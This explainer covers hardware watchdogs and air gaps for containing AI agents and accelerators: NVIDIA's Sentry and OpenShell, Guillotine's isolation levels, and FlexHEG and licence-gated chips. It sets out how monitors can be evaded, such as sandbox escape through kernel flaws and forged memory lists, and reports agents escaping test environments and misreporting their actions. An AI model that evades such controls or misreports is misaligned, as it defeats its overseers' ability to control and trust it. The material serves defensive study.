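# Hardware watchdogs beside AI accelerators, and the air gap as an alternative

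## What watchdogs, separate processors and air gaps are

A hardware watchdog for AI is a device that monitors an AI system from outside and can block or halt its actions. It may monitor an agent, which is an AI model with software that lets it use tools, files and networks to carry out a task. It may instead monitor the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic for training or running a model. In either case, the watchdog runs on its own processor or circuit, so software on the monitored machine cannot simply switch it off.

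For years this was mainly a research proposal. In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA announced a watchdog called Sentry. The company said that reports of agents escaping test environments had helped drive the work, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). One objection is that a watchdog from a chip supplier draws customers into a walled garden, a platform whose supplier decides what may run on it or connect to it. An older and cruder alternative is the air gap, which leaves a system with no network connection to the outside.

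### The path of an agent's request

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The agent's software runs on a host, a server with an ordinary main processor (CPU) and an operating system. It sends the model a prompt, a long text containing the company's instructions, a list of the available tools and the relevant parts of the program. The model usually runs on accelerators in other servers. An NVIDIA engineering post on the company's data-centre hardware describes this division of work, in which GPUs run the model while CPUs execute tools, prepare prompts and check results.

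The prompt reaches the accelerators through the host's network connection. In many servers that connection is a plain network card that the host's operating system controls. Some newer data centres instead use a data processing unit (DPU), a second computer between the host and the rest of the network that handles traffic and security and runs its own software. NVIDIA's current model, BlueField-4, has 64 processor cores and its own memory, and carries up to 800 gigabits per second. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes a full system in which Rubin-generation accelerators run the models, Vera CPUs run the agents and their tools, and BlueField-4 runs the watchdog.

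The accelerators process the prompt and produce a reply, which travels back to the host. Suppose the reply asks to run the program's tests and then download a newer version of a code library. The model can only produce text, so the agent's software carries out both requests. The tests run on the host without using the network. The download uses the network connection again, this time to reach the internet. The software then adds both results to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model, which starts another round. One task can take many rounds.

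A device on the network connection can therefore observe only part of the agent's work. It can inspect a download as it happens, but a command run on the host crosses the network only as text, first in the reply that proposes it and again in the next prompt, which includes its output. If the agent writes a script that runs for an hour, the network may carry nothing from that script until it finishes. Monitoring the connection also loses its value if traffic can bypass the device, so NVIDIA (2026) specifies that the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. In NVIDIA's design, the DPU also reads the host's memory from outside the host to cover activity that doesn't cross the network.

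### Watchdog timers, and what the AI proposals change

The name comes from a much simpler device, the watchdog timer, which is a counter that runs towards a limit. In normal operation, the computer's software regularly restarts the counter. If a fault freezes the software, the counter reaches its limit, and the timer puts the machine into a safe state and typically reboots it. Small embedded processors often have such a timer on the chip; in other computers it sits on a chip near the main processor or on an expansion card. Windows applies the same idea to GPUs in software. If a GPU spends more than two seconds (the default) on a job, Windows tries to interrupt the job and resets the card if that fails.

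A watchdog timer checks only whether the software restarts its counter on schedule, so it needs no information about what the program is for. An agent that is opening a database it was never meant to access still passes this check, because its software keeps restarting the counter on time.

The AI proposals keep the timer's separateness and its power to intervene, but replace its test. An AI watchdog has to sort the activity of a *working* machine into permitted and forbidden, so it can miss harm or stop legitimate work. Some of this sorting is mechanical, such as allowing an agent to contact only certain addresses, but some depends on the meaning of what an agent writes or does, which is much harder to put into a rule. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"), from the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent everything an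 operator (the organisation that runs the agents and writes their rules) would want it to.

A second difference is that a watchdog timer stops the machine unless it keeps receiving good signals, while most AI watchdogs let activity continue until they detect a reason to intervene. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of chip designs closer to the watchdog timer, in which accelerators would compute only if they held a cryptographic licence. If the licence expired without being renewed, the chip would stop, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

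### Four places to put a watchdog

A watchdog is *inline* when it sits in the path of the traffic and can block a request before it passes. It is *out of band* when it runs outside the observed system, where that system cannot reach or alter it. A single device can be both. To *quarantine* an agent is to cut it off from models, tools and networks, while to *halt* is to stop the computation itself. (The word "quarantine" is narrower in ordinary computer security. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, uses it for the isolated storage of infected files.) The distinction matters because one set of accelerators can serve many agents at once. An operator can quarantine one agent and leave the others working, whereas halting the chips stops them all.

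The table gives what each position allows in principle. Sentry belongs in the top row; the watchdogs in the other rows are research proposals.

| Where the watchdog sits | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| On the network path, for example on a DPU | Prompts, replies and calls to remote tools, provided it can decrypt them; also the host's memory, if the hardware gives it access | A single request; all of one agent's access to models, tools and networks. It does not by itself stop the accelerators |
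| On the accelerator chip or its memory bus (the wiring between chip and memory) | How much computation the chip does, the data moving in and out of memory, possibly which other chips it is linked to | The chip's computation, or its links to other chips |
| In a sealed enclosure around the chip | Whatever crosses the enclosure's wall, such as power and data cables, and attempts to open it | Power and connections; it can also erase the secret keys the chip needs if someone breaks the seal |
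| On separate supervisory processor cores, beside the cores that run the model | The memory and state of the model's cores, and each request they make to the outside | Individual requests, or the model's cores as a whole |

The options in the table involve a trade-off between how easily people can read the activity and how directly a device can control it. On the network path, activity is still in a form people can read, such as an address, a file name or a paragraph of instructions. At the chip, it consists of long runs of numbers, and the same kinds of multiplication are used for a harmless letter and an attack on a bank. But a watchdog on the chip can stop the arithmetic directly, which a network device cannot do. Hardwareluxx points out that Sentry's controls are on the separate DPU, not in the GPU. Supervisory cores are meant to provide both advantages, but they require a specially designed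 processor. An enclosure helps least in understanding what a model is doing and most in preventing physical tampering.

A watchdog in the network position can also miss the large amounts of data that accelerators exchange with one another. In NVIDIA's systems, a dedicated link called NVLink carries much of this data, while the DPU in a GPU server mainly handles traffic that enters and leaves, such as user requests and stored data. A watchdog on the DPU would therefore have little to inspect during a large training run, in which thousands of chips pass intermediate results to one another. NVIDIA says its BlueField Astra system extends the DPU's control to the network that joins the computing servers, which narrows the gap somewhat. But controlling who may use that network reveals little about what the data on it is for.

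### What counts as an air gap

CISA's glossary defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and any logical connection between them "is not automated", so data crosses only when a person moves it. That person often uses a USB drive or similar device, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*. CISA took its wording from CNSSI 4009, a glossary for US national security systems. The standards agency NIST draws on the same document, though NIST's *Glossary* warns against treating its entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions for any particular field.

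That caution is reasonable, because the wording could cover two machines on the same wireless network, which have no physical connection in the everyday sense. In 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for the certificates behind secure websites, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), writing from the browser company Opera, replied that the test should be whether anyone can overcome the separation without physical manipulation. Some vendors also sell "logical air gaps", which use software to separate systems on one network. These fail both Josefowitz's test and the first of CISA's conditions. Here, an air gap means no network connection of any kind.

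Three other measures often come up in the same conversation, and all of them leave a connection in place.

A *firewall* blocks unwanted traffic or programs and lets the rest through. CISA's definition covers a program within a computer's operating system; data centres also run firewalls on network equipment. An *allowlist* (CISA uses the older word "whitelist") names the hosts, programs or network ports that have permission, and the system refuses everything else. A *sandbox* is a software environment that restricts what a program can reach. A web browser, the familiar example NVIDIA (2026) uses in presenting its own platform, runs each page in isolation so that a malicious one cannot infect the rest of the computer, though the page still loads over the internet. NVIDIA's sandboxing software for agents, OpenShell, works similarly. According to NVIDIA (2026), the sandbox restricts the agent's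 access to files and processes, while a separate supervisor checks outgoing requests against a policy and lets through those that satisfy it.

With all of these, safety depends on a rule being right and on the software enforcing it correctly. For example, an allowlist might let agents contact only one internal server, to fetch code libraries. If that server is connected to the internet, a flaw in it could give an agent a way out, even though the agent never contacted a forbidden address. An air gap around both the server and the agent's machine removes that route.

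An air gap surrounds the whole installation. Inside it, a network still joins hosts, accelerators and internal tools, because an agent cannot work without access to its model. The agent can reach every machine that the internal network and its rules allow, and may do damage there without internet access.

### Three different threats

People argue for these devices in response to three different dangers, and whether a given device is useful depends on the danger.

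One is an agent that exceeds its task, even though nobody has broken in and the agent may only be trying to do the job it was given. Help Net Security reports that NVIDIA lists ordinary triggers for this: a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions. In the example above, the firewall blocks the download of the code library, and the agent looks for another way to get it. Long tasks give these problems more chances to occur. NVIDIA attributes the 2026 escapes to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions. It adds that some of the agents misreported what they had done, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account. NVIDIA sells the remedy, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. CISA's closest term is "insider threat", meaning an entity with authorised access that could use it to do harm.

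An intruder who gains full control of a server's operating system can also switch off or deceive the security software running on it. So can an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the host. NVIDIA argues for moving security onto the DPU because security software on the host shares resources and trust boundaries with the programs it protects. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DOCA Argus Enhances AI Security with Real-Time Threat Detection* states that attackers can see and disable security software on the host, while software on the DPU keeps running after the host is compromised. The article largely repeats NVIDIA's claims and reports no independent test, but the logic is sound enough as long as the DPU itself has no exploitable flaw.

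An owner who wants to evade a rule is a different sort of adversary, because the owner holds the machine. O'Gara and colleagues consider this case when they discuss chips that report how much computation they have done, prove where they are, limit how many of them can work together, or run only with a licence. Their examples include accelerators diverted to countries under US export controls, and customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. An owner can open the case, replace parts and take as long as necessary, so O'Gara and colleagues want protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

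A device built against one of these threats may do nothing about another. Hardwareluxx notes that the operator's policies determine what Sentry permits. That suits an operator worried about intruders or its own agents, but it doesn't prevent an operator from breaking an export rule, since the operator can write a policy that allows it. A licence on the chip could stop an unlicensed owner from training a model, but it would let an agent on a properly licensed chip delete a customer's files. An air gap shuts out remote intruders and keeps a straying agent off the internet. It can also help an owner evade inspection, because a chip with no outside connection cannot send reports to an inspector.

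## The case for a watchdog on a separate processor

NVIDIA's case for Sentry addresses two of these threats, the agent that exceeds its task and the intruder who takes over a server. The company argues that operators can rely on a control only if the agent or intruder cannot reach it. During 2026 NVIDIA moved its controls first out of the agent's software and then off the agent's machine.

### From OpenShell to Sentry

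OpenShell came first. NVIDIA presented it at its GTC conference in March 2026, together with NemoClaw, a package for running OpenClaw, an always-on open-source assistant that can extend its own abilities. In the announcement, NVIDIA warned that such assistants become harder to trust as they become more capable. OpenShell was still an early, software-only preview. NVIDIA described a sandbox for each agent, an engine that checked actions against a policy, and a gateway for operators to manage the rules.

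On 28 September 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combined OpenShell, by then generally available, with Sentry. The launch followed calls from some leading AI companies for a slowdown in AI development, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). Sentry came as part of a reference design, a blueprint that server makers and cloud companies can build from. Help Net Security reports that it needs supported hardware.

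NVIDIA said in its launch release that more than 100 organisations were working with the platform's technologies. For example, SpaceXAI was using the platform for its Cursor coding agents and Grok models. Salesforce had connected OpenShell to Slack so that staff could approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. Many of the integrations in the release involve only OpenShell, and the release includes no case in which Sentry stopped a customer's agent.

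The OpenShell Reference Architecture, the full Rubin, Vera and BlueField system described earlier, followed on 21 October 2026. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that agents "can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". NVIDIA named OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta among the companies working with the design, and Help Net Security reports that NVIDIA described it as available immediately. On the same day, NVIDIA's engineers published an account of how Sentry works.

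### The argument from separation

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do, for example by writing in the prompt that it must not change customer records. But the same model interprets the rule and carries out the task, so if it misreads the rule or gives the task more weight, nothing else stops it from breaking the rule. NVIDIA calls the result "agent drift", which Abinaya (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*, explains as movement away from the operator's original instructions. NVIDIA observes that an agent can complete its assignment and still cross a security boundary. The company concludes that nobody should expect agents to govern their own behaviour fully, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*.

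An operator can go further and put a check into the agent's own software, such as a function that asks for approval before any change to a database. But an agent that can write and run code may also be able to edit the check's settings or access the database without calling the function. NVIDIA says that in all the recent security incidents, the agent bypassed controls at the application layer (the model, its tools and its data) to complete its assigned task.

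OpenShell therefore puts the check outside the agent's program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces OpenShell's restrictions, so they still hold when the agent runs code it has just written or starts other programs. Network requests go through a supervisor. According to NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, the supervisor can allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps real passwords and access keys away from the agent, so the agent cannot leak them, and inserts them into a request only after the request has passed its checks.

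But OpenShell runs on the same machine as the agent. Its sandbox depends on the host's kernel, and an agent that finds a serious flaw in the kernel might take control of both the kernel and the sandbox. Other security software on the host has the same weakness, which is why NVIDIA adds a second guard on the DPU.

When the watchdog runs on a separate processor, an agent that has broken out of its sandbox and taken over the host needs another flaw, in a different machine, to disable the watchdog. NVIDIA overstates this protection when it says attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies on its DPUs. Part of the DPU's software has to read text that the agent wrote, and a bug in how it reads that text could give the agent a way in.

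NVIDIA also claims an advantage from secrecy, describing Sentry as beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge". An agent that cannot see its monitor has more trouble testing what the monitor fails to detect. The secrecy can only be partial, though, because the agent can infer from a refused request that something refused it.

### How Sentry observes an agent

Sentry combines several programs on the BlueField-4, which sits on the server's only path to the model. They all use DOCA, NVIDIA's software for its DPUs.

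DOCA Tower handles the traffic as a proxy, a program that receives each message and passes it on. NVIDIA built it on an open-source proxy called Envoy. Most traffic of this kind uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, which normally hides the contents from anything between the two ends. To read a message, Tower ends the encrypted connection itself, decrypts and inspects the message, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. This generally requires the agent's machine to accept a certificate that the proxy presents in the destination's place. Tower then compares the request with rules that the operator has written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for evaluating such rules. It also inspects the replies.

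DOCA Argus, which is older than Sentry, covers the host itself. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* presents it as a way to detect threats in containers (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run). The DPU copies small parts of the host's memory directly, without using the host's processor. To interpret this raw data, Argus first identifies which version of the Linux kernel the host is running. It then uses a map for that version to locate the kernel's lists of running programs, and translates what it finds into a readable account of programs, files and connections.

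Argus compares this account with what should be there. One check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. If a running program's hash doesn't match the approved one, someone has replaced or modified the program. Argus also checks the commands that started each program and the libraries it loads. NVIDIA says Argus can detect, among other things, unauthorised programs, unexpected libraries and "reverse shells", which let an outsider control a machine remotely.

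These checks suit ordinary software better than they suit agents. NVIDIA's method relies on containers made from the same image behaving consistently, which is reasonable for a program that does the same job every day, but a coding agent writes new programs as part of its job. NVIDIA's list of suspicious events includes the use of bash, a standard command line that coding agents use all the time, so an operator would have to adjust the checks to avoid constant alarms. Reading memory from outside can also mislead the monitor, because an intruder who controls the kernel can alter the lists that Argus reads in the host's memory, which NVIDIA calls the "authoritative source of truth". This is an old way to hide a program, and a monitor has to cross-check several parts of memory to catch it.

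Some unwanted behaviour breaks no written rule and involves no unapproved program. In these cases, Sentry can use classifiers, AI models that sort messages into categories, to look for signs that an agent has drifted from its task. An operator can run the classifiers inline, where they can stop a message but also delay it, or out of band, where the message goes through and the warning may come afterwards.

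A related program, DOCA Vault, controls access to files. The DPU presents remote storage to the host as a local disk, so each attempt to open, read or write a file passes through the DPU, undetected by the host's operating system. Vault uses information from Argus to identify the program making each request, and can let one program read a file while refusing another. This gives the DPU some control over activity that, from the host, does not appear to use the network.

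### One forbidden request from start to finish

Suppose the agent from earlier has to fix a test that fails because one customer's record contains an invalid country code. The proper fix is to make the program handle invalid codes, but correcting the record would also make the test pass. The operator allows the agent to read customer records through an internal web service but forbids it to change them.

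1. The model's reply proposes a command that corrects the record. The reply passes through the DPU, where Tower decrypts it and a classifier compares it with the task. Editing data is a normal part of fixing programs, so suppose the classifier sees nothing unusual and lets the reply through.

2. The agent's software runs the command inside its sandbox on the Vera CPU. OpenShell's supervisor finds that the request would write to a service for which the agent has only read access, and refuses it. In most cases the matter would end here, without any need for Sentry.

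3. Now suppose the agent exploits a flaw in the kernel, leaves the sandbox and finds a working password elsewhere on the host. It starts a new program that contacts the service directly. The supervisor no longer sees the request.

4. Argus, reading the host's memory, finds a running program that matches nothing on the approved list. It raises an alert.

5. The request reaches the DPU on its way out of the server. Tower decrypts it, sees that it would change a record, and checks it against the operator's rules. Those rules can also take account of which program sent the request, and whether that program is an approved one. Both checks give a reason to refuse.

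6. Sentry blocks the request. If the operator's policy calls for it, Sentry also quarantines the agent.

7. The DPU keeps a record of the request, the alert and the response. Its reports carry attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software produced them, and the records are tamper-evident, so that an investigator can tell if someone has changed them. The agent cannot erase them by wiping the host.

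Sentry is useful mainly in steps 4 to 7, after the software on the host has failed. If it detects only what the supervisor would have refused anyway, it adds just a second refusal and a better record. NVIDIA accepts this division of labour and calls the software boundaries "essential".

### What cutting off the model achieves

An agent cannot choose its next step without a model. If the connection to the model is cut, the agent's software can still send prompts, but it gets no replies, and the round of prompts and actions described earlier stops. This makes the path to the model a good place for a watchdog. Cutting that one connection stops the agent from planning with any of its tools, so the operator doesn't have to foresee every tool it might misuse.

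The quarantine does not necessarily stop a program that the agent has already started. If the agent launched a script an hour ago to delete old files, the script can keep running on the host without the model. Sentry can block the script's network traffic, and Vault can reject its requests for files in remote storage, but work that stays within the host's processor and memory is harder to stop from the DPU. The quarantine also depends on the agent having no access to another model, so a rule that let it visit a website with a public chatbot, for instance, would give it a substitute.

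NVIDIA says that Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. Sentry is not part of the GPU, and NVIDIA does not describe it as halting the accelerators, so it is of little use for shutting down a training run. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the popular name in its headline, but the article calls the system a safety net rather than a universal "off switch".

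The watchdog's position can also depend on how a company runs its agents. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents keep the agent's main loop, which talks to the model, on one server and carry out its work in sandboxes on another. NVIDIA and Anthropic have connected this service to OpenShell and BlueField so that customers can control what the agents reach through those sandboxes. A DPU beside such a sandbox would see the agent's actions but not its conversation with the model, which would take place elsewhere. The DPU could stop the agent from reaching a database, but whoever runs the other server would have to cut off the model.

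### NVIDIA's performance figures

NVIDIA has published several figures for Sentry and the DOCA software beneath it.

| NVIDIA's claim | What a test would need to establish |
|---|---|
| Sentry quarantines and stops an agent in milliseconds | How many milliseconds, and whether the count starts when the agent acts or when Sentry detects the act |
| Sentry on BlueField-4 increases agent capacity by up to 20% | Which security software the comparison system was running, and what work the agents were doing |
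| DOCA detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only "agentless" tools, which inspect a machine without installing anything on it | The actual detection times, and which threats the test included |
| DOCA enforces network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second | How much of that speed remains when Tower decrypts messages and classifiers read them |

These are all the supplier's own claims. Help Net Security, Hardwareluxx and Gulf News each attribute the milliseconds figure to NVIDIA, and none reports its own measurement.

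The figure is plausible for the simplest case, because network hardware can take well under a millisecond to drop a message that breaks a fixed rule. A classifier that has to read a long prompt will take longer, and the total delay matters more to the operator than the speed of the final block. A decision by a person or a business system takes even longer. NVIDIA says an integration with the software company ServiceNow lets businesses revoke an agent's access across software and hardware "within seconds", according to Help Net Security.

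Security software usually slows a system down, but Sentry probably frees CPU capacity by moving the work to the DPU, as NVIDIA says of its DPU security in general. The 20% figure would be right if monitoring software had been using one sixth of a CPU's capacity, since removing all of it would leave room for 20% more agents. An operator whose monitoring used 5% would gain only about 5%, and one with no such software would gain nothing. The calculation leaves out the DPU's price and power consumption.

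### Who writes the rules

Sentry enforces rules that somebody has to write, which is the clearest limit in the press coverage. Gulf News notes that it works with predetermined boundaries and cannot prevent every harmful or unexpected action. Hardwareluxx likewise stresses how operators configure their policies. Running the watchdog on a separate processor does not remove this limit. If the operator in the example above had allowed changes to customer records because another task required them, OpenShell and Tower would both have let the request through, even though they run on different processors. Only a classifier might have flagged it.

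NVIDIA's main answer is that OpenShell denies all access by default, and the operator grants only what the task needs. If the operator forgets a rule, the result is a blocked request, which is usually better than a breach. But NVIDIA also says that blocked actions are one cause of drift in agents. A strict policy may produce more of the behaviour that the watchdog is there to catch, at least until the operator has worked out which permissions the agent needs.

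Operators can adjust the rules while an agent is working. NVIDIA says OpenShell can apply new permissions as developers approve them and log every decision to allow or deny. The Slack integration sends these requests to staff as messages. This makes strict rules more practical, but someone has to judge each request properly, even when there are dozens in a day.

Permissions can combine in unintended ways, especially when a company adds an outside service with its own permissions. A tool called the policy prover can check for this. The operator first states a boundary, for example that no agent on a certain team may change customer records. The prover then uses formal logic to examine what the policy permits. According to NVIDIA, it can either establish that the permissions stay within the boundary or produce a specific action that would cross it. A reviewer can use that action to correct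 the policy before any agent uses it.

This is better than checking a long list of rules by reading it, but the operator still has to state the right boundary. The proof also covers only the permissions in the prover's model. If the customer-records service has a badly designed "read" request that also updates the record, the policy can pass the check and the agent can still change the data.

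## The case for hardware that can stop the accelerator itself

Because Sentry leaves the accelerators running, it does little about a training run, a stolen accelerator or a copy of the model on a server that has no DPU. Several researchers have therefore proposed hardware that can stop the computation itself. Their designs differ largely because they have different threats in mind.

The popular term "kill switch" is too broad to identify these designs, because companies also use it for software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources an agent needs, which is closer to quarantining the agent than halting it.

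### Watchdogs between the processor and its components

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) made an early proposal for hardware AI watchdogs in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*. They assume that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, could modify any software, including safeguards, and steal any encryption key that an ordinary processor handles. They would therefore put the safeguards on the data bus, the wiring that carries data between the main processor and the other components.

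One proposal describes four watchdogs. The first calculates a hash of each stored program and lets the program into the computer's memory only if the hash is on a trusted list. The second checks access to the user's files, and the third looks for suspicious network traffic. The fourth freezes the CPU for a millisecond and searches its memory for programs that the ASI has altered. Each watchdog keeps instructions and data on separate internal paths, so nothing it receives from the monitored machine can run as a program.

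The proposal also includes a kill switch for every computing device in the world. A radio broadcast or an internet message could trigger it. A component in the device could also trigger it if a regular "All-OK" signal stopped arriving, much like a watchdog timer.

This is a concept paper, and its watchdogs protect ordinary computers, not AI accelerators. Equipping every device would be an enormous task, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want governments to have the power to destroy unequipped devices in an emergency. The hash check can't detect an approved model that misbehaves without any change to its files. Later designs also use separate wiring and a signal whose absence causes a stop.

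### Separate cores for the model and its supervisor

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) apply the same separation inside a single machine. They start from the hypervisor, a program that runs several "guest" systems on one computer and keeps them apart. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent one server to several customers.

On a normal server, the guests and the hypervisor share processor cores and caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The hypervisor's activity leaves traces there. A guest can sometimes detect these traces, for instance by timing its memory reads, and work out what the hypervisor has been doing. Mickens and colleagues worry that a malicious model could use such leaks to study its confinement and find a way out.

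Guillotine therefore has two kinds of core. *Model cores* run only the model's software, while *hypervisor cores* run only the supervisor and have their own memory. No wire leads from the model cores to that memory. But a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, or power it down. It can also prevent the model from creating new executable code, to stop the model from improving itself while it runs.

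These are all CPU cores, and the accelerators are separate devices that the model cores cannot contact directly. To use a GPU, a disk or the network, the model's software writes a request into shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request, passes it to the device if acceptable, and writes the result back to shared memory. It can keep new work from reaching the GPU by refusing these requests.

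The drawback is that the supervisor has to handle every exchange with a GPU, which adds a delay that Mickens and colleagues do not report measuring. They also want the supervisor to be able to inspect each step of the model's calculation. The private wiring they describe leads to the memory of the model cores, but they describe no equivalent for the memory of the GPU, which does most of the calculation.

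Guillotine has six levels of isolation.

| Level | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can use its devices and connections under supervision |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
| Severed | It loses every device and connection, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and the system disconnects its cables in a way that people can reverse |
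| Decapitation | The same, but the system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

Guillotine's "severed" level quarantines the model, and its "offline" level halts it. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, calls Guillotine "air-gapped", but at the standard level the model can still use the network through the supervisor.

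The supervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it. Any three of the seven administrators can also move the model to a stricter level, but relaxing the level takes five. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model manipulates some of the administrators. The model would have to persuade five of them to gain more freedom, and it would also need five to prevent a stricter level, because any three who remained loyal could still impose it. The weakness is that three careless or malicious administrators can shut down a service that works properly.

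The supervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving the other's signals, the system goes offline. An attacker who cuts the control cable would therefore halt the system.

Guillotine relies on a separate detector to determine what counts as misbehaviour. It supplies the detector with evidence and acts on the result. It is designed to contain a hostile model that is already trained and in use, and does not address the training run that produced it. Mickens and colleagues describe Guillotine in a workshop paper and report no prototype. The design would need a new kind of processor, and they acknowledge that they can only speculate about the models it is meant to contain.

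### A sealed processor on the accelerator's data path

Guillotine protects people from the model, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, mainly concern the owner of the chips. In *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a developer that needs to prove it is obeying a rule, such as a limit on the computation used in a training run, without showing its model to an inspector. Their design has three parts.

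The *guarantee processor* is a small computer that observes the accelerator and checks its work against the rules. If the work complies, the processor signs a certificate, which the developer can show to others without revealing the underlying data. The rules can change only with the approval of parties named in advance. The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator if it checks only samples of the work. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and a processor that repeats the work of one unit needs about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

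The *interlock* lets the guarantee processor control the accelerator. It sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so it can hold them back until the accelerator runs out of work. This requires no knowledge of how the accelerator works inside. The interlock can also monitor which chips exchange data, and how much, which reveals more about the size and shape of the whole job than the arithmetic on one chip does.

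The interlock can also encrypt the data that leaves the accelerator. The guarantee processor creates a key and shares it only with approved chips, so no other chip can read the data. This prevents an owner with permission to train on 1,000 accelerators from secretly connecting another 5,000 to the same run.

Petrie and Aarne estimate what this encryption would cost on an H100, an NVIDIA accelerator that can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. They allow 75 operations per byte:

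- The H100's NVLink connections carry up to 900 billion bytes per second. Encrypting all of it takes 6.75 × 10¹³ operations, or about 3% of the chip's capacity.
- The chip exchanges about 3,000 billion bytes per second with its own memory. Encrypting that would take about 11%.
- The slower connection to the rest of the server carries 128 billion bytes per second, which would take about 0.5%.

These are rough estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could do better. The estimates still show why the interlock's position matters. An interlock closer to the chip's core can observe more, but it has to keep up with far more data.

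A *secure enclosure* surrounds all this, because an owner could otherwise rewire the accelerator to bypass the interlock. A simple enclosure is tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspections are possible. To prevent any use after a break-in, the enclosure has to detect the break-in and disable the chip automatically. Sensors can detect drilling because it changes the electrical properties of a fine mesh of conductors in the walls, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The enclosure could then release a stored electrical charge to burn out the chip. A more experimental option is a reactive powder on the chip's surface that could destroy it with heat.

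Sealing an accelerator is harder than sealing the small security chips that already use such enclosures. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat through a wall that is supposed to keep tools out. If many accelerators share one enclosure, some will eventually fail and nobody can open it to replace them, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips. They concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

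Replacing an existing part would be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and can, with the right settings, read the accelerator's memory. A FlexHEG interlock there would sit in much the same place as Sentry and would also miss NVLink traffic that stays among neighbouring chips. Building the parts into new accelerators would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power consumption and is far from being a sealed interlock that can stop the accelerator.

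### Chips that stop without a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the lock across the chip instead of concentrating it in one processor. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks each control something simple but essential, such as part of an addition or a switch that routes data left or right. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results become useless. Each block works as follows:

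1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block holds back its part of the work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip passes it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which is part of its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
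5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day, they would use about 3.7 trillion licences in five years. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁶. Petrie's total for the licences is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error, but the chance would still be negligible.

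The blocks need very little silicon. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 1,000 blocks would use 0.05% of them, and 10,000 blocks would use 0.5%.

The large number of blocks is the main defence. An attacker has to disable block after block without damaging the useful circuits beside them, whereas in computer security finding one flaw is usually enough. Petrie considers a secret project with a billion dollars and good hardware engineers that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a group might cut into the circuits with a focused ion beam, but it would need to make thousands of precise cuts on every chip. The blocks also contain no secrets to extract, because they store only public keys.

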